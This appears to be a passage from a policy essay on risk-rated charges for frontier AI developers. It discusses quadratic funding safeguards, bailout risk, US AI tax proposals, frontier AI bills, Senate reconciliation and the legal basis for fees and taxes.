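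This is the right amount of research for developers, but for everyone else only if the charge is accurate. If the agency charged a tenth of the expected harm, developers would count only a tenth of the public's benefit when deciding what research to fund. They would also have little reason to support research that might reveal a new danger and raise all their charges. The government would need to pay for that research directly.

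Trout warns that the scheme needs defences against fraud and collusion. A developer could commit fraud by splitting its $4 million among 100 fake contributors, which would raise the project's funding to $400 million, with the government paying the other $396 million. There are few frontier developers, so officials could register them and count each company and its subsidiaries as one contributor.

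Collusion is harder to stop in such a small industry. Suppose two developers each have a project that benefits only themselves. If each puts $1 million into its own project, each project gets $1 million. If each instead splits the same $1 million evenly between the two projects, each project gets $2 million with matching funds. Officials could limit the matching money for any project, or refuse to match gifts between companies that regularly fund each other. But developers with a sincere interest in the same research would look much the same as colluders. Trout acknowledges that quadratic funding needs more testing.

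### Permission and rescue

Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat taxes in general as permission to take the risk, and they may treat this charge the same way. A developer sued after a disaster might argue that it had already paid. Lawmakers could rule out that defence in advance and specify that paying the charge does not exempt a developer from any safety rule. The developer would not pay twice for the same harm if the charge were limited to harm that damages could not cover.

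A fund could also lead developers to expect a rescue. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects a government rescue after a disaster to leave its shareholders with $80 billion. The shareholders would lose only $20 billion, so they would have less reason to prevent even accidents the company could pay for. Trout replies that governments already provide this protection without charging for it. But creating a fund might make a rescue seem more certain.

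The best protection is to pay the victims and let the company's owners lose their money. Its essential services could continue under new owners, as often happens when a bank fails. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would bar its fund from bailing out AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But a later Congress could repeal the ban or pay for a bailout with other money.

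### Taxes proposed in the United States

American politicians have proposed many taxes on AI, mostly to share its profits or help people who lose their jobs. The table shows four of the best known. None of the payments would depend on the risk of a catastrophe.

| Proposal | What the payment would depend on | Main uses of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | The company's stock, half of which it would hand over | Yearly payments to the public, health care, education and housing |
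| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Undecided; options include use of power and water, advertising profits and windfalls | Job training, energy and water systems |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's data centre tax | Energy use | Health care, education and support for unemployed workers |
| Representative Greg Casar's tax | Token sales or product revenue, with a rate that rises with unemployment | Creating jobs |

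Sanders's bill is the most detailed of the four. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, it would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, which would include data centres and advanced robotics as well as models. Models would count only if developers trained them with more than a set amount of computing power, which the commerce secretary would update each year. A company that refused to hand over its stock would owe a $1 million penalty on top of the tax.

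Senator Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent yearly payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The fund could not sell its shares, so the payouts would have to come from dividends, according to Roll Call, but many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

The tax would not make a dangerous project less attractive to a company's remaining shareholders. Suppose a project would earn $8 billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying a company worth $100 billion. The owners compare a gain of $8 billion with an expected loss of $100 million. If the tax took half the stock, they would compare $4 billion with $50 million and make the same choice.

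The bill could still reduce the risk through the votes attached to the public's shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use those votes to block decisions it considered harmful. It could refuse a profitable project that threatened millions of people. But the yearly payments would depend on the same companies' profits, so the commission would face pressure to let profitable projects continue. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them, according to Leddy.

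The fund would also be a poor source of compensation after an AI disaster, because the disaster would probably lower the value of the AI shares it holds. And the bill could leave some developers less able to pay damages themselves. Companies such as Alphabet would have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days, so accident victims might no longer be able to collect from Alphabet's search profits.

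Senator Mark Kelly's plan, released on 17 September 2025 (Akin, *Sen. Kelly Unveils “AI for America” Plan*, 2025), leaves more undecided. *AI for America*, the roadmap from Kelly's office, describes its list of ways to charge companies as a starting point for discussion. Its most useful idea for a risk charge is to make the fund's money mandatory spending, which continues without a new vote each year. A programme that had to stockpile vaccines over a decade could then plan ahead.

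In a magazine article that her office republished as *Warren for TIME* (2026), Warren proposes an excise tax (a tax on a particular product or activity) on the energy that data centres use, with larger centres paying more. Her tax most resembles the flat charge on computing power described earlier and, like that charge, would not reward better safeguards. She mentions cyberattacks as a danger that policymakers should regulate, but does not base the tax on that risk.

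Casar has proposed an AI tax whose rate would change with a measure of harm, in this case unemployment, which the government already publishes every month. Nobody publishes a similar figure for catastrophe risk.

Avi-Yonah's proposal is closer to a risk-rated charge. Officials would score each AI program on indices of harm, such as how often it makes up false statements or how much copyrighted material it was trained on. A worse score would mean a higher income tax, and officials could add indices as new harms appeared. But because the charge would be an income tax, it would miss dangerous programs that earned nothing.

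He would also treat each program as a legal person, separate from the company that owns it. Owners would have to either put the program in its own company or accept full liability for whatever it did, and he expects all of them to choose the separate company. That would make it easier to tax one program without taxing the rest of the business. But it would be a serious mistake for catastrophes, because victims could collect only from the small company, not its much richer owner.

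Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Federal tax law, by contrast, encourages companies to buy more computing equipment. A permanent rule, in place since 2025, lets them deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the first year. Almazora (2026) reports in *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* that Meta's federal income tax bill fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, although its profit hardly changed. A charge on training runs would partly offset the government's subsidy for the same activity.

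Proposals in other countries are at an early stage too. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes most ideas from governments, companies and academics as lacking detail. The European Union's AI Act can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, but it does not charge developers that follow the rules for the danger that remains. Britain's digital services tax, introduced in 2020, takes 2 percent of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. It could be a model for collecting a charge from foreign companies, but the amount owed does not depend on risk.

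### Bills on frontier AI

The main federal bills on catastrophic risk rely on tests, permits and liability instead of prices. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

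Their comparison mentions no tax, fee or compensation fund in any of the three. A short summary could leave out a minor fee, such as one to cover testing, but probably not a charge of billions of dollars. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Like the Future of Life Institute's model bill, it would help victims win lawsuits but would not help them collect more than a developer has.

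The bills could still provide the evidence that a risk-rated charge needs. Evaluators working inside a company would see test results before a model's release, including results the company might not want to share. Under the other two bills, independent organisations would do the checks. If Congress later added a charge, the agency could use this evidence to decide which developers had earned a discount.

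The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers could pay damages for an accident that size, so an upfront charge would need a definition that starts at much larger losses.

### A route through the Senate

A charge might be easier to pass than a safety rule. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. President Trump could still veto a tax, though he has shown some interest in giving the public a stake in AI companies.

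Republican senators disagree about taxing AI developers. Senator Mike Rounds fears a tax would slow American developers and move the work to China, while Senator Josh Hawley called the push for one "not bad", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

The Senate's Byrd rule limits what reconciliation can include. A senator can object to any provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its purpose. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. In 2025, Republicans wanted to use reconciliation to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that concerns about the rule led a Senate committee to rewrite the plan as a condition on broadband funding.

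A charge that raised $10 billion a year would clearly affect the budget, but opponents could still argue that the money was incidental to the goal of making AI safer. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress passed through reconciliation in 2022, is a helpful precedent. It charged oil and gas companies for methane leaks above a set level, starting at $900 a tonne, and a company could lower its bill by fixing the leaks. Three years later, a new majority used reconciliation to postpone the charge until 2034, so developers might doubt that an AI charge would last long enough to justify expensive precautions.

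A charge so high that nobody paid it would be more vulnerable, because it would work as a ban and raise no revenue. A requirement to get a permit or pass a safety test would probably fail for the same reason. Congress might therefore be able to enact a charge with 51 Senate votes but need 60 for the permit that should accompany it.

### Taxes, fees and rates based on a survey

An agency would need Congress's authorisation to impose the charge, even if it were called a fee. In American law, a fee generally pays for something that the payer receives, while a tax raises money for the public. Federal agencies have a general power to charge for their services, but in a 1974 case about cable television, the Supreme Court limited those charges to the value of what the agency provides to the payer. Only Congress can authorise a charge based on the wider public interest.

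If officials spent $5 million reviewing a training run, they might recover that amount as a fee, but they could not use the same power to charge $10 billion for the harm that the run might do to other people. The charge in Trout's programme is more like a fee, because the government would take over the developer's liability in return. But for the developer worth $100 billion in the earlier example, that protection is worth only $0.1 billion, so it would receive nothing for the other $9.9 billion of its charge.

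Congress would therefore have to authorise the charge clearly, and if it was a tax, the bill would have to start in the House of Representatives. Congress could let an agency set the rates. The Supreme Court allows this as long as the law gives the agency a clear enough principle to follow, and in 1989 it held that taxes do not need a stricter test. The FDIC already sets banks' rates based on the probability and size of the losses they might cause.

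In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a charge whose rate is based on outside estimates. The Federal Communications Commission makes telephone companies contribute to a fund for rural and low-income customers, and it changes the rate every three months using forecasts from a private organisation. The Court accepted the law's lack of a dollar limit because the commission could collect only what the fund needed, and it accepted the private forecasts because the commission kept the final decision.

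An agency could probably use an expert survey on similar terms, if the law required it to charge for expected uninsurable harm and left the final estimate to officials. But a budget for telephone subsidies is much easier to check than the odds of a catastrophe. The same instruction could produce a charge of $80 million or $80 trillion, and a court might decide that Congress had left too much to the agency. Developers could also ask a court to overturn a rate that the agency had not properly explained. Officials would have to say why they used the mean of the experts' answers instead of the median, a choice that could change the charge a hundredfold.

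Congress could reduce that risk by writing a table of rates into the law. It might charge $100 million for a training run in the lowest band of danger, $1 billion in the next and $10 billion in the highest. The agency would then use tests and inspections to place each developer in a band. Experts could advise Congress on the rates before it voted. The charge would be easier to defend in court, but Congress would have to pass another law whenever new evidence showed the rates were wrong.
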